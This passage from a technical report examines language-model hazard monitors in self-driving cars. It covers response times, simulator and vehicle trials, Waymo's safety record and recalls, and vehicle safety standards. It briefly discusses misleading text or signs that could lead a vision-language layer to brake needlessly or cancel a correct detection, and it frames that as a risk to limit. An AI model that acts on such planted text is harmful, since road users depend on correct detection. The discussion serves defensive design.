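| Misleading words | Does not interpret sentences | May treat them as evidence or instructions |

Developers can limit the new risks by choosing how much authority to give the language layer. If either the detector or the language layer can raise an alarm, misleading text may cause needless braking, but it can't cancel the detector's own alarm. If both must agree, the same text could cause the language layer to block a correct detection. Lin and colleagues avoid this danger by preventing their VLM from deleting a car that the vehicle's own detector found.

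## Response time, simulator trials and trials on vehicles

A language layer can identify a hazard correctly and still warn too late. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres in 500 milliseconds and 5 metres in 180. A car with the braking limits of the Uber test vehicle described earlier would need about 74 metres to stop from that speed. If a hazard came into view at that distance, the car would hit it at about 50 km/h after a 500-millisecond delay in braking, and at about 30 km/h after a 180-millisecond delay.

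### Where the time goes

Alpamayo's cameras supply images ten times a second, so a hazard that appears just after one image can go unrecorded for up to 100 milliseconds. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) timed the stages after image capture in Alpamayo 1.5, a ten-billion-parameter model, on a workstation graphics card. The last column gives the times after they made the model faster.

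| Stage | Original time | Distance at 100 km/h | Time after speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 87 ms | 2.4 m | 12 ms |
| Processing image and prompt tokens before writing | 165 ms | 4.6 m | 47 ms |
| Writing the reasoning | 272 ms | 7.5 m | 45 ms |
| Producing the path | 193 ms | 5.4 m | 47 ms |
| Total | 717 ms | 19.9 m | 151 ms |

Writing the reasoning takes longer than any other step, although the text averages only about 16 tokens. The model writes one token per pass, so the time grows in proportion to the length. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports about ten tokens a second on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. At that rate, a car at 100 km/h travels another 2.7 metres for every extra token. The model usually wrote 11 to 20 tokens, which takes one to two seconds. The 256 tokens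 that its settings allow would take 25 seconds.

The wait can also be nearly twice the time of one pass. If the model works on one set of images at a time, a hazard that appears just after a pass begins can't be detected until the next pass ends. At 717 milliseconds a pass, the worst-case wait is 1.4 seconds, or 40 metres of travel. Braking force then takes time to build up. The Uber limits allowed full braking only after another 1.4 seconds, a delay already included in the 74 metres above.

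A workstation card is also faster than most computers that fit in a car. On the Jetson Thor, a compact NVIDIA computer, Alpamayo 1.5 took 3.8 seconds to produce one path. A car moving at about 100 km/h travels 105 metres in that time. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, which lists models up to Alpamayo 2 Super, describes them as cloud-based models for training smaller ones, not as software to run in a vehicle.

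### Shortening the wait

Li and colleagues' speed-up came mostly from avoiding repeated work. Three-quarters of the images in each input were also in the previous input, so the faster version encodes only the newest image from each camera. A small draft network predicts the reasoning in blocks of eight tokens, and the main model checks each block in a single pass, accepting 5.6 tokens on average. The path stage reuses earlier results for four of its eight refinement steps, and most weights use four bits.

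The guessing works because the reasoning is short, formulaic and largely determined by the scene. An unusual hazard may need unusual wording, so the draft network could guess wrong more often and the text could take longer to generate. The published times are averages, and the model may be slower in the scenes where its reasoning matters most. On the Jetson Thor, even the faster version takes 944 milliseconds, during which the vehicle travels 26 metres.

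A smaller language model can shorten response time. *MindDrive* (2025) describes a driving system whose language model has only half a billion parameters. It successfully completed 55.1 per cent of its simulated routes, against 54.6 per cent for ORION, which took about twice as long to respond. The language model takes about 50 milliseconds each for decisions and actions, but encoding the images takes 400 of the system's total of about 540, so shrinking the language model further would save little time.

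Developers can also consult the language model less often. *DriveWAM* (2026), which introduces the planner that Fu and colleagues ran without a VLM, also describes a version that takes guidance from a VLM every four seconds. Each query takes only 125 milliseconds, but the planner may be following guidance that is almost four seconds old, and a car at 100 km/h covers 111 metres in that time. Guidance that old could work for a long construction zone, but not for a child who runs into the road.

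### Alpamayo 2 Edge

In November 2026, NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model meant to run in the car on the company's DRIVE AGX Thor computer. *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes it as having two billion parameters and writing reasoning only when needed. The page's summary, which NVIDIA labels as AI-generated, puts the time from image to path at 160 to 190 milliseconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 5 metres. The figure is NVIDIA's own, and the summary doesn't specify whether it covers a scene in which the model writes a full explanation.

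*英伟达博客发声*, an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), reports that the model skips written reasoning when it classes the driving as routine. It outputs a single marker and then the path. NVIDIA has not described a separate risk detector that makes this choice, so the model has to learn it in training. The training explanations centre on moments when a recorded car changed what it was doing, for example by starting to brake.

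Reasoning on demand lowers the average delay, but the longest delays still occur in complicated scenes, where a car may have the least time to react. It also depends on the model's first classification. If the model classifies a hazard as routine driving, it skips the reasoning that might have corrected the mistake. A developer would need to report delay and recall for hazardous scenes separately from those for ordinary driving.

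NVIDIA also reports that reinforcement learning in a simulator improved closed-loop driving by 48.9 per cent over the best version without that training. The comparison tested the training method rather than the use of language, so it is not evidence that reasoning helps. Leiphone adds that the trained model averaged about 15 kilometres per at-fault crash or road departure over 875 simulated scenarios, each run three times. The figure is useful for comparing models within one simulator, but it is not a crash rate for real roads.

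### A fast check and a slower judge

The idea of letting a car or robot act safely while a language model is still running dates back to at least 2024. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) took the text-based monitor that Elhafsi and colleagues had tested in CARLA and split its task into two parts.

The first part is a fast check for anything unfamiliar. A detector describes the scene in words, and a small language model turns the description into a vector without writing anything. The system compares this vector, *e*, with the vectors *e*ᵢ stored from the robot's normal operation:

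anomaly score = − max over stored vectors *i* of *s*(*e*ᵢ, *e*)

Here *s* is the same cosine score that CLIP uses. A high anomaly score means even the closest stored scene is a poor match. Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that about one normal observation in 20 exceeds it. The detector and the small model together ran about 19 times a second on a compact onboard computer.

An alarm triggers a larger language model, which reasons in writing and then either has the robot continue or picks one of a few prepared fallbacks, such as landing in a field. Meanwhile, the planner computes a path to each fallback and makes all the paths share their first *K* steps, where *K* is the maximum number of steps the language model may take to answer. The robot follows the shared part, usually slowing down. If the answer arrives within *K* steps, the scheme guarantees that the chosen fallback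 is still possible.

In 500 simulated drone flights, the system always reached the fallback that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the model's delay did so in 23 per cent of flights, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting the danger did so in 15 per cent. These figures are strong evidence for allowing for the delay when planning. They don't measure the language model's judgement, because a safe landing in the wrong place would count as a success.

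The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. When the researchers timed real queries over the internet, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. The simulated drone flew at about 2.5 metres per second, so it would travel less than 8 metres in 3.1 seconds, while a car at 100 km/h would travel 86 metres. A car could gain that time only by slowing early, and a check that flags one normal observation in 20 would make it slow down often.

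Sinha and colleagues also tested the two parts separately. For the slower judge, they gave language models written descriptions of anomalies that an air taxi might meet, some dangerous and some harmless. Written reasoning raised GPT-4's recall from 65 to 89 per cent and its false-alarm rate from 6 to 10 per cent. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it cut the false-alarm rate from 54 to 28 per cent but also cut recall from 97 to 82 per cent. This is one of the few direct tests of written reasoning for judging hazards, and for GPT-4 the gain in recall looks clearly worth the extra false alarms. However, the descriptions named the relevant objects, so the models did not have to find them in an image.

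The fast check did well on the driving scenes without any written reasoning. Using vectors from a model with seven billion parameters, it caught 95 per cent of anomalies with 5 per cent false alarms. GPT-4V, which received the images and reasoned in writing, caught 89 per cent with 10 per cent false alarms. However, the fast check had the advantages of perfect lists of the objects present and stored normal scenes from the same routes. The stored scenes can matter a great deal. In a version that used CLIP on the images, the false-alarm rate rose from 5 to 57 per cent when the stored scenes came only from other routes, so a car with such a check might often raise false alarms on new streets.

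The driving scenes tested only detection, and the system did not control a car. The researchers did fly a real drone, which diverted when another drone occupied its landing place and carried on when the unfamiliar object was only a keyboard on the ground. This demonstration showed that the parts work together, but it covered only a handful of situations, too few to measure how often they fail.

Later designs still use a slow model to make the judgment but change the system around it. Runwal and colleagues' monitor takes about 500 milliseconds per answer and processes the video directly, without waiting for a separate anomaly check. Other researchers run the model outside the vehicle.

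### Using the language model only in training

*LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a VLM to label training data for a small classifier that then runs without the VLM. The VLM judged one frame in every ten from simulated drives, and the other nine were given the same label. A second network learned to compress the camera images into a short list of numbers and to predict how those numbers would change. The classifier uses this list to score the present moment and 50 predicted steps into the future, then adds the scores.

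The CARLA tests covered three situations: an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, a construction zone and a stopped school bus. GPT-5-mini, queried about each frame, served as the comparison. The "changed scenes" used the same three rules in places that looked different, with only ten training clips for each.

| Measure | Small classifier | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar scenes | 89.5% | 94.1% |
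| Recall, familiar scenes | 94.4% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy, changed scenes | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Recall, changed scenes | 87.4% | 89.7% |
| Lead time, emergency vehicle | 1.5 s | 0.05 s |
| Lead time, construction zone | 3.3 s | 0.25 s |
| Lead time, school bus | 2.8 s | 0.45 s |
| Median time per answer | 9.4 ms | 2,917 ms |

The classifier answers in well under the 100 milliseconds between camera frames, although Cheng and colleagues timed it on a workstation, not in a car. GPT-5-mini's time includes the round trip to a cloud service, so it overstates the time an onboard VLM would need. The lead times seem to leave out this delay. If it were included, GPT-5-mini's warnings would arrive roughly two and a half to three seconds after each hazard began.

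The classifier warned earlier but also raised more false alarms, which the table does not show. The published accuracy, recall and share of safe frames together imply that it flagged about 25 per cent of safe frames in the emergency-vehicle clips, 15 per cent in the construction clips and 6 per cent in the school-bus clips. GPT-5-mini flagged fewer than 2 per cent in each. Some of the classifier's false alarms are probably early warnings, because a flag raised before the marked start of a hazard lowers accuracy but increases lead time. Lead time does not penalise false alarms, so a system that flagged every frame would score highest on it.

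The classifier may also have learned to recognise the staged scenes. In one school-bus example, its score started to worsen when the car began a right turn, before it reached the bus. This could be real anticipation, or the classifier could have learned that right turns in these clips tend to end behind a bus. In half an hour of ordinary simulated driving, it flagged 0.98 per cent of frames, or about 18 seconds of alarm. Without the final step, which stops the alarm from flickering, it flagged 8.29 per cent.

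These results suggest that a car may not need an onboard language model to detect hazards that a developer can name in advance. *Orion-Lite* and *TacitVLA* had similar results for planning. The VLM in *LSRE* only supplied labels, and Cheng and colleagues did not train the same classifier on labels written by people, so it is unclear whether the VLM offered any benefit beyond cheaper labelling. They also did not test any kind of danger missing from the training clips, and a classifier trained on three rules has no obvious way to handle a fourth.

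### Trials in which the system drives

Several simulator trials let a model's output control the vehicle, but they vary something other than the presence of language.

Li and colleagues compared the original and faster versions of Alpamayo 1.5 in 100 simulated clips. The faster version had a lower collision rate (0.15 against 0.19) and left the road less often (0.32 against 0.41), but more often had the car facing the wrong way for its lane (0.51 against 0.45). With only 100 clips, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The trial is some evidence that the speed-up did no great harm.

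Alpamayo 1 normally writes a separate explanation for each path it proposes. Jeon and colleagues had it write one explanation for all the paths. Combined with a faster path stage, this cut the time for six paths from 13.3 seconds to 4.1. In the simulator, the car travelled an average of 137 metres before its first failure with a shared explanation and 132 metres with separate ones. A failure could be a collision, leaving the drivable area or straying more than 4 metres from the recorded route. The extra explanations therefore had no measurable benefit, though the trial did not include a version with no explanation.

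Two trials described earlier come closer to what is needed. Ling and colleagues tested SimLingo with and without written reasoning, and in the Uber study Alpamayo-1.5 stopped for invented obstacles. In both trials the model plans its own path, and neither trial adds a separate hazard monitor to an otherwise unchanged driving system.

Trials with real footage can be less like road tests than they sound. In *DriveSOTIF*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained small VLMs to describe perception risks and recommend actions, then tested them on university campuses, city streets and dashcam recordings. A good recommendation, such as slowing down in fog, is useful evidence about the model's judgement, but it doesn't show how a car would behave if it acted on every recommendation.

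A paired trial on vehicles would run the same routes with the monitor on and off, and count collisions, human interventions and needless stops in each condition. It would have to be large. Suppose drivers intervened 20 times without the monitor and 10 times with it over the same distance. A gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the monitor had no effect.

### A safety check on a robot arm

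Robot arms are easier to test than cars, and *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a machine supervised by a VLM can still act dangerously when the VLM misses a hazard. The study used pairs of simulated tasks that need almost the same movement but differ in danger. In one pair, the arm puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove. A VLM checked the task at the start and about every 20 steps, and the arm was made to hold still if the VLM classified the task as unsafe.

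Across seven kinds of hazard, the check caught an average of 77 per cent of unsafe tasks and stopped an average of 10 per cent of safe ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but it also stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire group. It caught none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet or a ring. A driving monitor with a good overall score could likewise miss one kind of hazard every time.

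The check also relied heavily on the written instruction. With both the instruction and the image, the VLM caught 83 per cent of unsafe tasks and stopped 14 per cent of safe ones. With the image alone, it caught 24 per cent and stopped 13 per cent. A car's monitor is closer to the second case because it receives no sentence naming the dangerous object and what is about to happen to it.

As another remedy, Chen and colleagues trained the arm's own model on examples of backing away from unsafe tasks. In trials on a real arm, the share of dangerous tasks it completed fell from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent, with no loss on safe tasks. These trials did not include the VLM check. In simulation, most of the failures that remained after this training were in pairs that looked or sounded alike, which suggests that the model had partly learned surface cues.

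Chen and colleagues' design would suit driving trials, which could pair a ball rolling into the road with the same ball behind a fence so that a monitor could not score well just by reacting to balls. They also recorded how far the arm got towards completing each dangerous task, because a clumsy arm can look safe by dropping things. A car that gets stuck can similarly look safe because it has fewer collisions, so a trial should also report progress along the route.

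### What simulators leave out

Many simulators pause the simulated world while a model computes, so the model's delay doesn't affect its results. Li and colleagues present their shorter simulation steps as a way to run more tests on the same computer, which suggests that their simulator paused too. If so, their collision rates don't include the benefit of answering half a second sooner. A fair test of a language layer has to keep the simulation running while the layer computes.

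Simulators also contain only hazards that somebody thought to build, so they cannot measure how often a language layer would recognise a danger that nobody had foreseen. Artificial images can cause errors that real ones might not, as when Elhafsi and colleagues' detector mistook a simulated stop sign for a picture.

Needless braking is especially hard to study in simulation. Its harm depends on the driver behind, and simulated drivers behave only as programmed. Simulated drives are also usually too short to estimate the rate of false alarms. A monitor that raised none in half an hour could still plausibly have a true rate as high as six an hour.

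Engineers can measure the monitor's false alarm rate more safely by running it in a real car for many hours of ordinary driving, without connecting it to the brakes. The car's own computer would determine the monitor's delay. The recordings could not show what would have happened if the car had braked.

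## Language models in vehicles on public roads

Waymo's driverless taxis cover millions of miles a week, far more than any trial described so far, and the company says a VLM helps them in rare scenes. Other companies have announced language models for driving. These may be software in the car, larger models used to train that software, or tools for labelling recordings. Only software in the car can interpret a hazard as the car approaches it.

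### What runs in the car

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the clearest public account of how much control a vision-language model (VLM) has over a car. Waymo trained its VLM using Google's Gemini, and the model supplies "hints" in scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash. Waymo found VLMs too slow and too poor at judging space to control the car on their own, so a faster network that combines cameras, lidar and radar handles immediate reactions. Slides by Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, show both networks feeding a third, which produces the driving actions. The VLM passes on part of its output as vectors, so a hint need not be in words.

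A separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. This protects the car from some bad hints, but it helps less when the VLM fails to recognise something, because a path into a closed road can pass these checks if the layer has no record of the closure.

The VLM in the car is probably a smaller version of the full-size model. Waymo said in its December 2025 account that its full-size models are too big to run in vehicles, so it trains smaller student models with a matching structure. Neither account gives the onboard model's size, how often it runs, when it entered service or which vehicles have it.

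Waymo also uses language in its simulator, where engineers can change scenes with written prompts, for example to simulate a tornado or an encounter with an elephant (Waymo, 2026). Such training could make a car safer even if the car itself had no language model.

NVIDIA's public statements about its Alpamayo models are harder to reconcile. In January 2026, Electrek reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had promised that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would ship with Alpamayo's reasoning capabilities, starting in the US in the first quarter. In its own release that month, reprinted in GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles*, NVIDIA described the models as tools for training only, as mentioned earlier. Both statements could be true if the car runs a student model trained by Alpamayo, but such a model may produce no language.

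The launch has also slipped. NVIDIA had expected the driver-assistance system on US roads by the end of 2026, but Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, updated in November 2026, gives the first half of 2027 for the US and Germany. Mercedes-Benz lists ten cameras, five radars and a computer capable of 254 trillion operations a second, but no language model. The computer's speed matches the rating of NVIDIA's Orin. NVIDIA built Alpamayo 2 Edge for Orin's successor, Thor. Momenta, a different partner, supplies the version already on sale in China.

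NVIDIA counted more than 600,000 downloads of Alpamayo models by August 2026, but that figure includes people who only wanted to experiment with them. NVIDIA also reports successful urban road tests of Alpamayo-R1, with a delay of 99 milliseconds. Those tests are evidence that such a model can run in a vehicle, but not that customers are driving with one. Alpamayo 2 Edge is too new to have a road record.

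Chinese carmakers have gone further in cars sold to the public. Li Auto first paired a driving network with a slower vision-language model, then in 2025 began supplying what it calls a vision-language-action (VLA) driver model. XPeng also uses the term VLA, but said in November 2025 that its second version goes from camera images to actions without first translating the scene into language. A model called a VLA therefore may not reason in words, and if it does, the car's path may not depend on them. In both companies' driver-assistance systems, the model can steer and brake, but the driver has to supervise it.

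Tesla is harder to classify. Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi say their systems are capable of humanlike reasoning. This claim is not evidence of a language component, because a network trained only on driving could also fit that description.

### What a fleet's safety record measures

Waymo publishes the most detailed record of any company discussed here. Its September 2026 analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five US metropolitan areas, up to the end of June. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. That works out to about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. The reduction was 93 per cent for injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 per cent for those involving cyclists.

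Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had by multiplying the average human crash rate in the areas where it operates by the distance its cars drove. It counts crashes regardless of fault, which avoids arguments over blame. Serious crashes are rare, so the totals are small. Up to March 2026, the company reported 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries, a 94 per cent reduction, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 50.

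Waymo did the analysis itself, and the human average includes drunk and tired drivers. Even so, a gap this wide is strong evidence that the whole system has fewer injury crashes than average drivers in those cities. The comparison doesn't show what produced the gap, because the cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps, a separate check on every path and remote staff, and Waymo limits where and when they drive.

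Waymo has not said when it introduced the VLM, which prevents even a basic comparison of its crash record before and after. Its published totals also combine years of software releases. By the end of 2025, its cars already crashed far less often than human drivers, with reductions of 82 to 92 per cent for three kinds of crash, according to the slides by Tsui.

Crash counts would be a slow way to measure the VLM's contribution, even if Waymo switched it off in half the fleet. Suppose the cars would have 10 per cent more injury crashes without it, raising the rate from the current 0.68 or so per million miles to about 0.75. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, Waymo would need about 2.4 billion miles with the VLM and another 2.4 billion without it. The fleet added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of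 June 2026, and at that pace the test would take about 24 years.

A larger effect could be detected sooner. If injury crashes rose by half without the VLM, about 115 million miles in each group would be enough to detect the increase, which the fleet could cover in a little over a year. But a component meant for rare scenes is unlikely to have an effect that large.

No company discussed here appears to have published a comparison of its road record with and without a language component. Research on Alpamayo compares results with and without written reasoning, but only in recorded scenes and simulation. Waymo evidently makes similar comparisons for other parts of its system. Its vice-president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. The article gives no figures, and Waymo has not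 described an equivalent test for the VLM.

### School buses, closed freeways and flooded roads

Investigations of failures show more than crash totals about how well a car understands a scene, because they sometimes record what the system detected before it went wrong. Waymo has recalled its software over three such failures since December 2025. They appear in three reports from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on school buses, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on freeway construction, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on flooded roads. Waymo supplied the explanations in these reports, so they are not independent findings.

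| Failure | Vehicles | Events listed | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations, September to November 2025 | The car stopped or slowed, then moved on too early | Software update, completed on 17 November 2025 |
| Driving into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries, April and May 2026 | The car failed to recognise the zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both | Limits on freeway driving, then a software update, completed by 29 June 2026 |
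| Driving into a flooded road | 3,791 | One, on 20 April 2026 | The car detected the water and slowed, but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive; Waymo was still developing a final remedy in May 2026 |

The school-bus fault lay in the cars' decision to drive on, not in recognising the bus. Waymo's software is designed to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. In August 2025, the company changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The fix made staying stopped for the bus a higher priority than getting out of its way. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

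In the recall report, Waymo says the system "reasoned that it should proceed". Engineers use "reasoned" for many kinds of inference, so the word doesn't show that a language model made the decision. None of the three recall reports mentions a language model, so its role, if any, is unknown.

Cars continued to pass school buses after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. These details are preliminary, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published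 them in March.

The car had detected enough to stop and send the right question, but a human agent gave the wrong answer. The question was in plain English, but ordinary software could have selected it from a list, so we can't tell from the wording whether a language model wrote it. A VLM in the car might have given the correct answer, but it could also have made the same mistake as the agent, with no one to correct it.

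In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools six. Waymo responded that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion. The January case suggests that the update may have worked as intended but been unable to prevent failures with other causes, such as a wrong answer from a remote agent.

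The construction-zone failures look more like the hazards developers want a language layer to address. In six cases in Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. A month later, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. A VLM can read a closure sign and connect it with a row of cones, so its hints might have prevented some of these failures.

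It is unclear whether Waymo's VLM failed in these cases. Waymo had described the VLM publicly four months before the first case, but it may not have been running in those cars. If it was, it may have missed the closure, or recognised it without changing the path. The official description fits all three possibilities because it doesn't distinguish failing to recognise a closure from failing to prioritise it. The remedy addressed both problems and also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made operational changes unrelated to perception, to identify planned closures better and give remote staff more ways to help.

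The flooded road is a simpler case. On a road with a 40 mph limit, the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove into it at reduced speed. Another warning about the water would have helped only if it had made the car stop.

A fourth case depends most on context. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. It was drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had been cautious enough for those surroundings. A camera may not have been able to see the child before they ran out, but the surroundings were a reason to slow down. A language layer could in principle prompt the car to do so, as could a rule that lowers the speed limit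 near schools at certain hours. The document opening the investigation makes no finding of fault and does not mention a language model.

### Records that would settle the question

Companies could measure what a language layer adds without waiting for crashes. The most useful record would be a log of every disagreement between the layer and the rest of the perception system. When only the layer flags a hazard, it has either caught something the other components missed or raised a false alarm. Reviewers could label a random sample of these cases to estimate the number of each.

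The log would also have to include the time of every alarm, because a language layer that flags a hazard a second before the detector may be useful even if both eventually flag it. Hazards that neither component flagged would not appear in the log, so reviewers would have to look for them in recordings of crashes, hard braking and requests for remote help.

Those requests would also make a good test of the layer, because each one marks a scene that the driving system could not resolve by itself. A company could run the layer on the same images under the same time limit, without giving it control of the car, and compare its answer with the remote agent's. Some school buses carry cameras that film passing traffic, which provide a third source of evidence. In the Austin case, the bus's video would have shown that the agent was wrong, so it could also have been used to score the layer.

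Needless interventions are common enough to count directly. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo's fleet drives about 550,000 miles a day. If a language layer caused one needless stop every 10,000 miles, the fleet would make about 55 a day, although a passenger taking five-mile trips would experience one only about every 2,000 rides. Outsiders would need the distance driven and the company's definition of "needless" to interpret such a count.

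The strongest design is still the on-off trial described earlier, with cars assigned at random in the same cities on the same days. Turning off a layer that may prevent injuries is hard to justify, but a company could run the comparison when it first introduces the layer. Waymo already installs some updates in stages. The school-bus update took 12 days to reach every affected car, and at the mid-2026 pace the fleet would drive about 6.6 million miles in that time. The fleet would have only four or five injury crashes over that distance, too few for a comparison. But if half the fleet used a layer that caused a needless stop every 10,000 miles, there would be about 330 of those stops, enough for the company to measure the rate of false alarms before installing the layer in every car.

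## What vehicle safety standards ask of a language layer

Before a company lets a language layer affect the brakes, it needs evidence that the change won't make the car more dangerous. Four documents describe how engineers assemble such evidence. None sets a minimum recall for a language model, so developers have to choose and defend their own targets.

### Four standards for different kinds of failure

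ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers harm from faults, such as a damaged memory chip or a programming error. The software part of the current edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing has gone wrong. A VLM that runs exactly as its developers built it and overlooks a mattress therefore has no fault in this sense.

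Engineers using ISO 26262 assign each hazardous event an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. They rate how severe the injuries could be (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The standard's lookup table gives the same result as adding the three ratings. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the component, but it does not correspond to a particular detection rate.

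ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough. Most errors researchers have found in language layers are of this kind. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers and mistakes by remote staff, such as the wrong answer that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies both ideas to AI components. It deals mainly with machine learning in general and gives no detailed guidance on particular methods. It also gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, so it probably doesn't cover a VLM that only labels training data.

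UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, covers the overall safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The standard applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), does not cover drivers' vigilance, so it only partly fits the driver-assistance systems that Chinese carmakers already sell with language models.

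One language layer could fail in ways that fall under several of these documents.

| Failure | Where it mainly belongs |
|---|---|
| A hardware fault corrupts the model's weights | ISO 26262 |
| The model mistakes a deflated ball for a shadow | ISO 21448 |
| Compressing the model stops most of its alarms | ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 |
| A driver stops watching the road because the warnings seem reliable | ISO 21448, as foreseeable misuse |
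| Someone puts up a sign to mislead the model | Probably security standards, since ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats |

ISO has marked all three of its documents for revision. The new edition of ISO 26262 had reached the working draft stage by March 2026, according to ISO's listing for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, and ISO began the same stage for ISO 21448 in July.

### Vehicle rules in 2026

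These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible tests and structured evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk (Xinhua, *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). They will also have to record data and report on the system's performance in use.

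The rules follow the same approach as UL 4600. In March, a co-chair of the drafting group told delegates that the drafts relied more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. A language layer therefore won't need to reach a particular score, but a manufacturer that relies on the layer to prevent crashes will have to show that it does.

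Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the UK and the US have endorsed the global regulation, but each still has to write it into its own law. China is preparing mandatory standards for cars that drive themselves, including those that need a driver ready to take over. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standards will also strengthen user training to prevent misuse.

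Until then, older and narrower rules apply. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, and UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance and requires the car to check that the driver is still engaged. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA intervenes afterwards, as it did with Waymo's recalls.

### Targets for the semantic observer

Unusually, Runwal and colleagues set safety targets for their VLM monitor. They carried out an ISO 26262-style hazard analysis for this monitor, a semantic observer that can trigger a fallback manoeuvre.

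| Hazardous event | Level | Target | Further safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observer misses a hazard | D | Recall of at least 90% | A second means of detection |
| The observer triggers a needless fallback | B | Precision of at least 80% | Several alarms in a row before the vehicle acts |
| The observer answers too late | B | At most 1 second | A timer that detects delays |
| 4-bit compression (NF4) silently removes most alarms on video | D | No use of NF4 on video | – |

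Runwal and colleagues conclude that their system meets the precision target but falls 13 points short on recall. However, they measured precision on still images and recall on video, and no configuration they tested met both targets.

| Test | Recall (target 90%) | Precision (target 80%) | Time per answer (target 1 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images, 4-bit, long prompt | 47.0% | 82.8% | 0.80 s |
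| Still images, 8-bit, long prompt | 45.1% | 84.1% | 1.33 s |
| Video, 16-bit | 77.3% | 37.8% | 0.49 s |
| Video, 8-bit | 75.8% | 38.2% | 0.79 s |

The 4-bit model was 43 points short on recall in the still-image test, and the 16-bit model was 42 points short on precision in the video test. The hazard analysis prohibits running the 4-bit model on video, so the two results can't be combined that way. Even the 82.8 per cent score was barely better than the score from flagging every still image.

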